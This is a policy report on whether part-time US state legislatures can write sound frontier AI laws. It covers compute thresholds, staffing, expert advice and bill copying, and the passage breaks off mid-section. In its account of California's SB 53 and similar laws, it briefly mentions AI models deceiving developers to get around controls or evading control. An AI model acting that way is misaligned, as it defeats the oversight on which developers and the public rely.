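# Can Part-Time State Legislatures Write Technically Sound Rules for Frontier AI?

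## What frontier AI rules require, and which legislatures are part-time

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their time, and in the United States the states wrote the first laws aimed at them. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with an act that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first in any state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

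Most state legislators legislate for only part of the year, with modest pay and few staff. Whether they can write sound rules for frontier AI depends partly on the rules, which contain more engineering detail than most statutes. It also depends on the legislature, because legislatures differ far more than the term "part-time" suggests.

### What the laws regulate

All three laws build their definitions on the term "foundation model." The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fit this description. A foundation model counts as a frontier model once its developer has used more than 10^26 operations to train it. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and a model's training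 compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. By those estimates, the state laws cover Grok-3 but not Llama 3.1-405B.

The same figure appears in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

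The statutes address rare, very large harms. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, to which a frontier model materially contributes, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that was already publicly available in much the same form does not count. The laws mostly do not cover biased hiring software or political deepfakes, however much total harm these cause.

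Criminal law already covers killing fifty people, but a frontier AI law also gives developers duties before anyone gets hurt. They must publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report certain incidents to the state. The statute therefore has to define in advance which models and events it covers and when each duty applies, and small choices of wording matter a lot.

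All three statutes count the operations used in both stages of training a model. Developers first train the model on a huge body of data, then train it further, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. If the statutes counted only the first stage, a company could stop just under the threshold and do the rest of the training afterwards.

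A developer that deploys a new model must publish a report on it, but the definition of "deploy" excludes giving the model to an outside group mainly for evaluation. Without that exception, a developer that asked outsiders for a safety check before release would have to publish the report at that point. A developer must also report an incident if a model deceives it to get around its controls and the behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception came up in a test designed to elicit it. Safety researchers provoke such behavior on purpose, and a drafter who did not know that could easily have required companies to report their own experiments as incidents.

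The statutes do not prescribe the safety tests. Each large frontier developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and describes them in its framework. This leaves the hardest scientific work to the companies rather than to legislators.

### Five tests of technical soundness

This report uses five tests of whether a law is technically sound: coverage, measurability, verifiability, coherence and durability. Much of the list comes from California's own deliberations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, advised lawmakers to consider how early a company can know whether a threshold applies to it, how hard it is to measure the quantity the threshold uses, and whether outsiders can check that quantity. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider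 the same questions, along with federal and international thresholds, when it reviews the law's main definitions each year.

Coverage is whether the definition includes the models that carry the risk. Training compute is only a proxy for danger, and the working group listed several of its shortcomings. It does not reflect how widely a model spreads through the economy. Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and video, need very different amounts of training compute. Developers have also been moving computation from training to when the model answers a question, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

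Company size is also a poor guide. The working group pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a hugely influential model, and cautioned against generic developer-based thresholds. The three states still use revenue, but only in addition to the compute threshold and only to decide which developers bear the heaviest duties. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

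A rule is measurable if a company and a regulator can both tell whether it applies. A compute threshold works well for the company, which can estimate its own training compute before training begins, but outsiders have more difficulty. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers a language model's training compute from its scores on standard benchmarks. When it tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, it gave a "speculative" estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 and thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The states' threshold falls within that range. Anthropic could resolve the uncertainty by disclosing the figure, but a regulator without the power to ask for it could not tell whether the law covered the model.

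A rule is verifiable if someone other than the developer can check compliance. An outsider can confirm within a minute that a company has posted a safety framework, but checking whether the company follows it is harder. The Illinois audit is meant to do that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier New York AI rule as a warning. That rule let regulated parties decide for themselves whether it applied to them, which resulted in "null compliance", where an outsider who finds no filing cannot tell whether a company broke the rule or was never subject to it.

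Coherence means that a law's terms are consistent with each other and with existing law. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. In the chapter on company reporting, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the chapter on whistleblower protection, theft that results in property damage also counts. There may be a good reason to let employees speak up about more than companies must report, but a compliance officer has to notice that the phrase has two meanings. Different state deadlines add to the work. A frontier developer has 15 days to report an incident to California and 72 hours to report the same one to New York or Illinois.

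The last test is durability, or whether the rule still works as the technology changes, and a fixed compute threshold is weakest here. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. Its median projection was about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) separately projected a median of 81 released models by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. Both forecasts extrapolate from the spring of 2025 and they count somewhat different things, but both show a threshold that once covered one or two models soon covering dozens.

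A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. Two years of that growth, starting from Grok-3, give a run of about 10^28 operations, a hundred times the states' threshold. A model just over the threshold would then be far behind the frontier, making the threshold too low for a law aimed at frontier models. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so the threshold could in time be too high to cover some dangerous models.

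No single threshold does well on all five tests. Testing a model's ability to help with a cyberattack measures risk more directly than counting operations, but the results arrive only after training, and experts don't yet agree on which evaluations to trust. A compute threshold is easy to apply early, but it goes out of date. The working group received more than 60 submissions on its draft. Commenters who addressed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all acknowledged significant flaws. The group concluded that compute may serve best as a first filter, and that lawmakers need a way to replace the metric as well as the number. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as benchmark results and the number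 of business users.

### Which legislatures are part-time

The standard classification is *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021), published by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the association that serves state legislators and their staff. It classifies legislatures by a combination of how much of a full-time job the work takes up, how much legislators are paid, and how many staff the legislature employs. Time on the job includes days in session, committee work between sessions, helping constituents and campaigning. Political scientists use a similar combination of session length, staff and pay to measure "legislative professionalism", which refers to a legislature's resources, not its members' skill.

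| Class | Number of states | Average time on the job | Average yearly pay | Average staff | States discussed here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 10 | 84% of a full-time job | $82,358 | 1,250 | California, New York, Illinois |
| Hybrid | 26 | 74% | $41,110 | 469 | Colorado, Texas |
| Part-time | 14 | 57% | $18,449 | 160 | Utah |

The time and pay figures come from a 2014 survey and the staff figures from 2015, although *Appendix B* to a Massachusetts government document still used the classification in 2024. Because of their age, the dollar amounts in particular are best read as a ranking. The boundaries between classes aren't firm either. Another version of the table from NCSL, with slightly different averages, puts Florida among the full-time legislatures, Hawaii among the hybrids and Utah in the most part-time group.

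By NCSL's classification, 14 states have part-time legislatures. In ordinary speech, "part-time" often covers any legislature that does not meet all year, which raises the number to about 40. Ballotpedia's *States with a full-time legislature* uses this broader definition, counting ten legislatures as full-time because they meet throughout the year and calling the members of all the others part-time. NCSL also classes these ten as full-time, but some of them meet for much less than a year. According to the Pew Research Center, the average session lasts 8.5 months in California but 4.7 in Hawaii and 4.0 in Alaska, close to the 4.6 months in Colorado, which has a hybrid legislature. A strict calendar test would therefore put the number of part-time legislatures above 40.

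Legislators' reports of their workload make the distinction between part-time and full-time legislatures even less clear. Squire (2017) cited a survey in which the median state legislator considered the post two-thirds of a full-time job. Even in South Dakota, where members reported the lightest workload, the figure was more than a third.

Staff may matter more for technical lawmaking than a legislature's full-time or part-time label, and staff size groups the six states in the table differently. In NCSL's 2021 staff census, California and New York each employed between 2,000 and 3,000 people during the session. Illinois, which NCSL places in a "full-time lite" subgroup, and Texas, a hybrid whose regular session comes only every second year, each had between 1,000 and 2,000. Colorado had between 300 and 499, and Utah between 100 and 299. Texas thus has little session time but a large staff,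 which the three classes don't show, so grouping it with Utah as "part-time" would be misleading.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, names California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted frontier AI laws. All three have full-time or nearly full-time legislatures, so their laws can show what a well-staffed legislature can write but are very little evidence of what a part-time one like Utah's could. The evidence on part-time legislatures is indirect and has to come from failed bills, laws on other uses of AI, and research on lawmaking in general.

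## Staff, session time and outside experts

A frontier AI bill goes through the same offices as a bill on water rights or barber licenses, and mostly the same people handle it. Hardly any of them know how a company trains a model. At least one person who does know should read the bill's text early enough to get it changed, which is less likely in a small legislature with a short session.

### From idea to vote

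A legislator sponsoring a bill may start with only a policy goal or with a complete text that somebody else wrote. California lets outside groups and individuals who write a bill appear on the record as its sponsors. *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger, 2022) used this practice to study how outsiders take part in lawmaking. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, in January 2026. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group in San Francisco, helped shape it, according to TechBuzz News (2026). Mistakes in the first draft tend to survive. If the draft counts only initial training towards the compute threshold and leaves out fine-tuning, nobody later in the process has the job of correcting it.

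The sponsor's idea then goes to the legislature's own lawyers. Williams's NCSL presentation, *Overview of Legislative Staff and Staffing Structures*, lists bill drafters, legal counsel, committee researchers and fiscal analysts among the usual staff. Utah has four central nonpartisan staff agencies, and Idaho has one. A drafting lawyer is good at fitting a bill into the existing code, and is the person most likely to ask why SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. But the same lawyer may not see why an incident-reporting rule needs an exception for deception that a safety test was designed to elicit.

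Committee and fiscal staff check the bill for other problems. A fiscal analyst has to estimate what the law will cost the state, which includes working out who will read the incident reports and whether the state already employs them. This is a useful check on whether the law's requirements can be verified, though there are few analysts for the workload. Utah's fiscal office has a director, 15 analysts and some support staff. A committee researcher with a free week could call a computer scientist and catch a bad definition, but a free week is hard to find in a short session.

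The committee hearing is usually the first chance for outsiders to object in public. HB 286 was due for its hearing on January 27, 2026, before a House committee on which Fiefia sits. Hearings work well for catching technical errors when a witness understands the subject and has no large stake in the result. On frontier AI, the most likely witnesses come from companies and advocacy groups. Members may hear two confident, incompatible accounts of how training compute works and have no staff member who can tell them which is right.

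Once a bill reaches the floor, legislators have very little time for detail. Brown and Garlick (2023), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, timed the Utah legislature over ten annual sessions. It passed an average of 462 bills per seven-week session, or 14 for each of the session's 33 working days. The median bill that passed waited 15 days from introduction to its first floor vote, then another 10 for its first vote in the other chamber. Excluding voting time, Brown and Garlick estimate that it got about 4.2 minutes on the floor in its first chamber and 2.2 minutes in the second. Senate rules call for two floor votes at least 24 hours apart, but only 54% of the bills that passed had both.

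An outside expert who first hears of a typical Utah bill on the day it is introduced has about two weeks to get an error fixed before the first chamber votes. The second chamber could in theory review the bill independently, but it mostly relies on the first chamber's work. Utah's legislators also have no personal staff, and many work other jobs during the session.

These are medians for all bills, including many minor ones, and a contested AI bill would surely get more attention. Utah's 45-day session is also near the short end of the range. Williams puts the average session at 120 days, about the length of Colorado's, while Wyoming's constitution allows 40 legislative days in odd-numbered years and 20 in even ones. Legislators also work between sessions. Squire, in *Full-Time and Part-Time Legislatures*, quotes a speaker of the Oklahoma House on the studies that members carry out in those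 months to prepare for the next session. A sponsor who uses that time well can bring a carefully checked bill to a 45-day session, but there will be little time to fix any problems found after that.

Session length also affects the last check on a bill, the governor's review. New York's legislature passed a negotiated amendment to the RAISE Act after the governor had signed the original. A legislature that meets for seven weeks would normally have to wait until the following year or return for a special session to do the same.

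### How political scientists measure a legislature's resources

Most research on this subject uses an index that the political scientist Peverill Squire created in the early 1990s. Squire (2023), in *A Squire Index Update*, calculates it from legislators' pay, the number of days in session and the number of staff per legislator. He divides each of these by the figure for Congress and averages the three results:

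score = (pay ÷ Congress's pay + session days ÷ Congress's session days + staff per member ÷ Congress's staff per member) ÷ 3

A legislature that matched Congress on everything would score 1, and one with no resources would score 0. The median state scored 0.235 in 2021. Congress is a high standard, especially for staff. *The State of State Legislatures* gives averages of 36.7 staff per member of Congress and 4.4 per state legislator.

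Utah scored 0.101 on Squire's index in 2021 and 0.061 on his version that leaves out session days. The first score averages three components, which add up to 0.303, and the second averages two, which add up to 0.122, so the session-day component is 0.181. Utah's legislature therefore met for about 18% as many days as Congress, while its pay and staff averaged about 6% of the congressional level.

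The session column in the table below uses the same subtraction. The last column comes from *A Report on Legislative Professionalism for the State of New Mexico* (Krebs and Rocca, 2022).

| State | Squire index, 2021 | Rank | Pay and staff only | Session days, as a share of Congress's | Permanent staff per legislator, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.732 | 1 | 0.681 | 0.83 | 17.5 |
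| New York | 0.699 | 3 | 0.526 | 1.05 | 13.0 |
| Illinois | 0.331 | 10 | 0.288 | 0.42 | 4.4 |
| Colorado | 0.269 | 19 | 0.163 | 0.48 | 2.3 |
| Texas | 0.215 | 27 | 0.182 | 0.28 | 11.4 |
| Utah | 0.101 | 46 | 0.061 | 0.18 | 1.3 |

The Illinois legislature's resources are much closer to Colorado's than to California's, even though it is classed as "full-time." Its frontier law is therefore better evidence of what a moderately resourced legislature can enact than that label suggests, although Illinois legislators had California's and New York's laws to work from.

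The session column should be read with some caution. New York appears to meet more often than Congress, and the same calculation gives Massachusetts a ratio of 1.45. Some states report only a session's opening and closing dates, so Squire has to estimate the working days in between. Several legislatures also extended their 2020 sessions because of the pandemic. Squire calls the session measure the index's biggest potential problem, but he keeps it because time spent on policy is part of what he wants to measure.

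Averaging also hides differences in staffing. Texas scores below Colorado even though it has five times as many permanent staff per legislator, because the index also counts its low pay and biennial sessions. Bowen and Greene argue that relying only on combined indices like this can limit research. Krebs and Rocca would separate pay from the rest, since it mostly affects who runs for office and how long they stay, while staff and session time affect what the institution can do. Their approach is more useful for a technical bill, because committee researchers can investigate a subject like training compute, while higher pay doesn't necessarily mean legislators know more about it.

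### What staff, time and term limits change

Krebs and Rocca reviewed several decades of this research and warn that nearly all of it is observational. States with large legislative staffs also tend to be populous and rich, so it is hard to separate the effect of staff from the effects of population and wealth. None of the studies they discuss measures whether a statute's technical definitions are right, so the research is only indirect evidence about AI law.

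With those limits, the findings on staff are mostly unsurprising. Krebs and Rocca report that better-resourced legislatures write more complex laws on technical subjects such as energy regulation, and that those with more staff are better able to oversee executive agencies. They recommend adding permanent staff as the best way to increase the capacity of New Mexico's legislature, ahead of longer sessions or a salary for legislators. Squire cites similar work, including a study that found more professional legislatures introduced more bills on scientific issues. Less professional legislatures are also more likely to copy bills from elsewhere.

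Some results fit this pattern less well. One study in Krebs and Rocca's review found that staff levels made no difference to whether legislatures required agencies to analyze the risks or costs of new rules. Another found that grassroots lobbying campaigns more easily influenced legislators with more staff, but had a harder time influencing those with longer sessions. Long legislative careers can also weaken oversight, which takes a lot of effort and wins few votes.

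The strongest evidence on session length concerns whether the two chambers check each other. Brown and Garlick studied more than 180,000 bills in 44 states over ten years and calculated how often the second chamber passed bills sent by the first. Second chambers stopped more bills in more professional legislatures, and session length was the component of professionalism most closely related to this. A high rejection rate does not prove careful reading, because a second chamber can reject a bill for purely political reasons, but careful reading is unlikely where the rate is very low and bills get two minutes of floor time.

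If legislators lack the time and expertise to settle the details, executive agencies may do it instead. Boushey and McGrath (2016), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Bureaucratic Influence in the American States*, looked at whether this happens. They compared the number of regulations that state agencies proposed and adopted from 1990 to 2010, more than 290,000 of each, with the gap between the salaries of senior executive officials and those of legislators. They used pay as a stand-in for expertise, reasoning that better-paid posts attract and keep more expert people.

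When the pay gap in a state widened by $1,000, its agencies proposed a little more than one extra rule per year. In Louisiana, where the gap ranged from about $46,000 to $97,000, the model implies almost 60 more proposed rules a year at the top of the range than at the bottom. Boushey and McGrath offer two explanations, which their data cannot separate. Legislators who know less than the agencies may pass vague laws and leave the agencies to fill them in, or expert agencies may act more on their own initiative when nobody in the legislature can challenge them. Neither session length nor spending on the legislature had a systematic effect on the number of rules, and adding term limits to the analysis did not weaken the result for pay.

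This is good evidence that weaker legislatures leave more policymaking to agencies, at least where weakness means low pay. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the rules, because Boushey and McGrath counted rules without judging them. For frontier AI, leaving more to agencies could even be an improvement, since an agency can hire an engineer and work all year, but the agency must have the expertise that the legislature lacks. Boushey and McGrath mention Montana as a state with both a citizen legislature and a less professional bureaucracy, where the likely result is less lawmaking by either one.

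Agencies also influence bills before they pass. Kroeger's *Bureaucrats as Lawmakers* (2020) tracked bills that legislators in 11 states introduced at agencies' request. Hardwick's *Limiting More Than Terms?* (2024) reports that agencies requested a larger share of bills where term limits or scarce resources constrained the legislature.

Term limits, which 15 states have by Hardwick's count, remove members just as they have learned a subject. That should make all this worse, though the evidence is mixed. Legislators in these states told surveyors that governors had become more powerful, according to a summary of Carey, Moncrief and colleagues' *Term limits in the state legislatures*. Other studies Hardwick cites found that Michigan's legislators came to see overseeing agencies as less of their job, and that California's requested fewer audits. Hardwick's own survey of agency heads found no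 difference in how often they had contact with legislators, but significantly less information-seeking in states with term limits. The survey received 110 replies from a population of 793, with none from Utah.

Researchers also disagree about whether term limits give lobbyists more influence. OpenStax's *State Legislative Term Limits*, a textbook chapter, cites research finding that legislators became more likely to consult lobbyists for information once term limits took effect. Civil Beat, a news site in Hawaii, reviewed analyses from other states and reported that special interests did not always gain influence and sometimes lost it. California has term limits, the top score on Squire's index and a frontier AI law, so term limits alone don't prevent a legislature from writing such a law.

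### Borrowed expertise

No state legislature employs enough AI specialists to do without outside help. The sources of that help differ mainly in who pays for the experts and how long they stay.

Advocacy groups are probably the easiest experts for a legislator to reach, because they make the first approach. They will draft text, find witnesses and explain the technology for free, in return for a say in what the law requires. There are not many of them. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a LessWrong post, Moses (2026) repeats an estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California. He names two groups there that concentrate on the most severe risks, Encode and Fathom, and asks readers to point out others. Encode also backed HB 286 in Utah. When the same few people advise several states, a small legislature can consult much the same specialists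 as a large one, but anything those specialists overlook is likely to be missed in every state's bill.

Universities are more independent, and every state has at least one. They can produce work like Krebs and Rocca's review of New Mexico's legislature, which the two University of New Mexico political scientists wrote with a foundation's support. Academics are less suited to helping mid-session, when a bill's sponsor may need an answer by the next morning.

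Science fellowships try to solve this by having scientists work inside state government. The California Council on Science and Technology places people with doctorates there for a year, many of them in legislative offices. The MOST Policy Initiative provides scientific advice to Missouri's legislature in a similar way. A fellow answers to the legislature rather than to a company or a cause, and can read a draft the day it arrives. But the fellow's field may be unrelated to AI, such as marine biology. Research training still helps a fellow tell evidence from slogans and know whom to call, but it isn't the same as having worked on large AI models.

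Legislators also learn from each other. James Maroney, a state senator in Connecticut, led a working group on AI policy with members from dozens of states, and Fiefia co-chairs a national task force on state AI policy. Such networks are especially useful to part-time legislatures because they continue between sessions and one well-informed member can answer questions for many others. But they also make it easy for legislators to copy the same wording, including any errors in it.

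A few legislators have technical backgrounds. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science and worked for the data company Palantir. Fiefia worked at Google and was head of partnerships at the technology company Domo when he introduced HB 286. A sponsor like this can spot a bad definition before the drafting office sees it, and can tell when a witness is bluffing. But a legislature has such a member only by luck, and if Fiefia left Utah's, much of its expertise on frontier AI might go with him.

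Defenders of citizen legislatures would say that they are meant to work this way, because members who keep their ordinary jobs bring current knowledge of farming, nursing or software that full-time politicians lose. Fiefia's case supports this argument, but the argument doesn't fit everyone who serves in low-paid legislatures. According to Squire's figures, retired people made up 29% of the House in New Mexico and 22% in North Dakota, compared with 1% in Pennsylvania. A retired engineer may be an excellent legislator, but would not have learned about frontier models at work.

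Outside jobs also create conflicts of interest. *What Happens When Insurers Make the Insurance Laws?* (Hansen, Carnes and Gray, 2018) studied 30 state legislatures from 2007 to 2012. Insurance is a good comparison for AI because insurance bills are highly technical and most attract little public attention. Legislatures with more members from the insurance industry considered fewer bills regulating insurance. Those members introduced a disproportionate share of the bills that were considered, and their bills were on average more favorable to the industry than their colleagues' bills.

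Hansen and colleagues do not assume that these legislators were corrupt. Some may have expected a job or campaign money, but others may have absorbed their industry's idea of good policy. The second possibility complicates the case for electing more technologists, because the experience that makes a member useful could also shape what the member thinks is reasonable. Such influence is harder to detect when it leads a member not to write a bill than when it slants one, because the slanted bill is public.

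It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier AI. Insurance agents live in every district, while the companies that train frontier models are few and mostly in California, so few legislators elsewhere will have worked for one. Fiefia and Bores also went against the pattern by sponsoring bills to impose duties on their old industry. But these two are a poor sample, because looking only at sponsors of AI safety bills leaves out legislators with technology backgrounds who chose not to introduce any.

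### California's second attempt

California had the best-resourced legislature in the country when it passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Moses, the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual third-party audits and be able to shut the models down promptly. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. One of his objections was technical. He said the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

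Newsom then convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. He asked for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and released its final report on June 17.

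The report's central idea was "trust, but verify." Companies would design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, but would have to disclose enough for others to check. The report did not endorse any bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was already working on a smaller bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. On July 9, 22 days after the final report, he announced amendments that turned it into a transparency bill. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the new provisions as drawing on the group's recommendations. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property, and report critical safety incidents. Newsom signed the bill in September, a year after the veto.

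The legislature that passed SB 1047 had more than 2,000 staff, and the same senator wrote both bills, so SB 53 was not simply a case of experts fixing the work of amateurs. SB 53 still starts from a compute threshold, so the expert group did not resolve Newsom's complaint about judging models by size. The group had more effect on what the law requires of companies. Disclosure replaced the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. This requires less technical certainty from the legislature because the state no longer has to know what a safe model looks like.

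Politics surely helped too, since a lighter bill is easier to sign and a governor will find it hard to reject his own panel's advice. Wiener's office said SB 53 wrote into law what leading developers had already promised to do voluntarily, so part of its technical content came from the companies. The expert group added a public account of the evidence, written by people with no bill to defend, that both the senator and the governor could rely on.

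Experts change jobs, however. When Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53, came out in November 2026, six of its 18 writers and advisers had changed jobs since working on it, according to its contributor notes. Cuéllar had gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser from the Foundation for American Innovation, had gone to OpenAI. Michael Chen had left Oxford for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under SB 53. Two others had joined the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and Ziosi had moved to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society.

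Cuéllar's move is the most striking, because he had helped lead the group whose report shaped the rules that now apply to his employer. According to the notes, he finished his part of the Carnegie report before the move, and they contain no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anyone's advice. The more general worry is that people who understand both frontier models and state law are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too. A state that depends on outside advisers could at least ask them to disclose job negotiations, as it might with its own officials. Chen's move shows that some of this expertise ends up in government, where the state can use it every day.

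### Repeating the process or using its results

The average part-time legislature had 160 staff in NCSL's 2015 figures, and *The State of State Legislatures* puts the average at 230, including people hired only for the session. California has about 2,100. But California's governor, rather than its legislature, convened the state's expert group, whose leaders came from two universities and a research institute. A small legislative staff is therefore less of an obstacle to setting up such a group. A governor in a part-time state could do the same, and the nine months it took would fit between two annual sessions. Legislatures in Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet every other year, which would leave more than enough time.

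Recruiting the experts would be harder. California could draw on Stanford and Berkeley, and most of the companies concerned are also in the state. Few other states can offer a leading AI researcher a comparable audience. Turning a report into a bill would also be difficult. Wiener's office needed 22 days, in a legislature with more than 17 permanent staff per member and with about two months left in the session. In Utah, 22 days is nearly half the session, and the sponsor would have no personal staff to help.

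It is also not obvious what a second report would add, since the evidence on frontier models does not vary from state to state and any state can use California's report and the comments it received on compute thresholds. A small legislature might follow the approach of HB 286, Fiefia's Utah bill, which defines a large frontier developer using the same compute and revenue figures as California. The bill departs from California's model to reflect Utah's priorities by requiring companies to publish plans for protecting children, and it sends incident reports to the state's existing Office of AI Policy for evaluation.

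That seems a sensible use of 33 working days, since the sponsor can spend them on what is particular to the state and leave the training compute calculations to people who have studied them. Borrowing still takes some expertise, though less than starting from nothing, because somebody in the smaller state has to work out which provisions depend on an institution it lacks. SB 53, for example, relies on a Department of Technology to review its definitions every year. A state that copied the definitions without the review would have a threshold that nobody was responsible for updating.

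## Copying bills: how it is measured and what it does to laws

The definitions in Doug Fiefia's Utah bill match California's. Legislators regularly take text from other states' laws, or from model bills, which outside groups write for legislators in many states to introduce. Political scientists call the shared wording text reuse and measure it mostly with techniques that computer scientists developed to catch plagiarism. Their studies cover subjects such as vaping, self-defense and recycling, not AI, so they are evidence about lawmaking in general, but they are still a useful guide to what happens when a legislature with few staff wants a law that another state has already written.

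### How to measure copying

One common measure is cosine similarity. A program counts how often each word appears in two texts. It then multiplies the two counts for each word, adds up the products, and divides by a figure that corrects for the length of the texts:

similarity = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + … + AₙBₙ) ÷ (√(A₁² + A₂² + … + Aₙ²) × √(B₁² + B₂² + … + Bₙ²))

Here A₁ is how often the first word appears in text A, B₁ is how often it appears in text B, and so on for every word in either text. The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Researchers often multiply it by 100.

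Take two invented clauses, using California's and New York's deadlines for reporting an incident:

- Clause A: "A developer shall report an incident within 15 days of the incident."
- Clause B: "A developer shall report an incident within 72 hours."

In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2018), Hansen, Jansa and Gray removed numbers, punctuation and very common words such as "the" and "of" before comparing bills. Doing the same here leaves seven different words.

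| Word | Count in A | Count in B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| developer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| shall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| incident | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| within | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| days | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hours | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The products add up to 6. The squares of A's counts add up to 9, whose square root is 3, and the squares of B's counts add up to 6, whose square root is about 2.45. The similarity is therefore 6 ÷ (3 × 2.45), or about 0.82.

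The clauses are close, as the high score suggests, but removing the numbers hides most of the difference between their deadlines, which a company's compliance officer would care about most. If a state copied California's law but lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the two texts would score a perfect 1, even though the copy would cover models such as Llama 3.1-405B that California's law leaves out. The score also ignores word order, so a clause requiring the state to report to the developer would look like an exact copy of one requiring the developer to report to the state.

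Any two laws on the same subject share a lot of vocabulary, even if no one copied. The average score in Hansen, Jansa and Gray's data was 63 out of 100, so a score of 60 is not a sign of plagiarism.

*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem of word order by using a method that biologists developed to match genetic sequences. The method finds the best-matching runs of words in two bills, adding points for each matching word and subtracting points for each mismatch or gap. In one of the paper's examples, an Alaska bill and a North Carolina bill both add a "compact for a balanced budget" to state law. The two passages number their articles differently and one has an extra "a", but the method still lines them up as one long match.

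This is more precise, but it takes too much computing to compare every pair among their 500,000 bills, so they compared each bill with the 500 that a search engine ranked as most similar. They also had to deal with boilerplate, the procedural language that appears in bills on every subject and can make unrelated bills look alike.

Neither method shows who wrote a passage. If two states' laws match, the later state may have copied the earlier one, or both may have used the same model bill. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) found that on some issues, states' laws derived from an interest group's text rather than from another state's experience. A legislator who copies a neighboring state's law may therefore be copying an interest group's text without knowing it.

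A high score also doesn't mean the copying was careless. Hansen, Jansa and Gray compared Florida's 2005 "stand your ground" law, on the use of deadly force in self-defense, with the version Oklahoma passed in 2011. The two scored 88, but Oklahoma had extended the legal protection to people defending themselves at work, a major change in very few words. If a legislator copied 95% of a frontier AI law and corrected its one bad definition, the resulting bill would also score very high.

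### Which legislatures copy most

Hansen, Jansa and Gray tested whether legislatures with fewer resources copy more. They collected nearly 400 bills that states had passed between 1982 and 2014 on 12 policies, including recycling of electronic waste, school vouchers, bans on selling e-cigarettes to minors, and "three strikes" sentencing. For each new law, they calculated its similarity to every law that other states had passed earlier on the same policy and kept the highest score.

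States that adopt a policy are not a random sample, which could distort the comparison. The analysis therefore has two stages. The first estimates how likely a state was to adopt the policy in a given year, based on factors such as its politics, its income, whether a neighbor already had the policy, and whether a model bill existed. The second estimates how closely the adopting states followed an earlier text, using the first stage to correct for unmeasured influences on both adoption and copying. For instance, a governor in a hurry might make a state more likely both to pass a law and to copy an earlier text.

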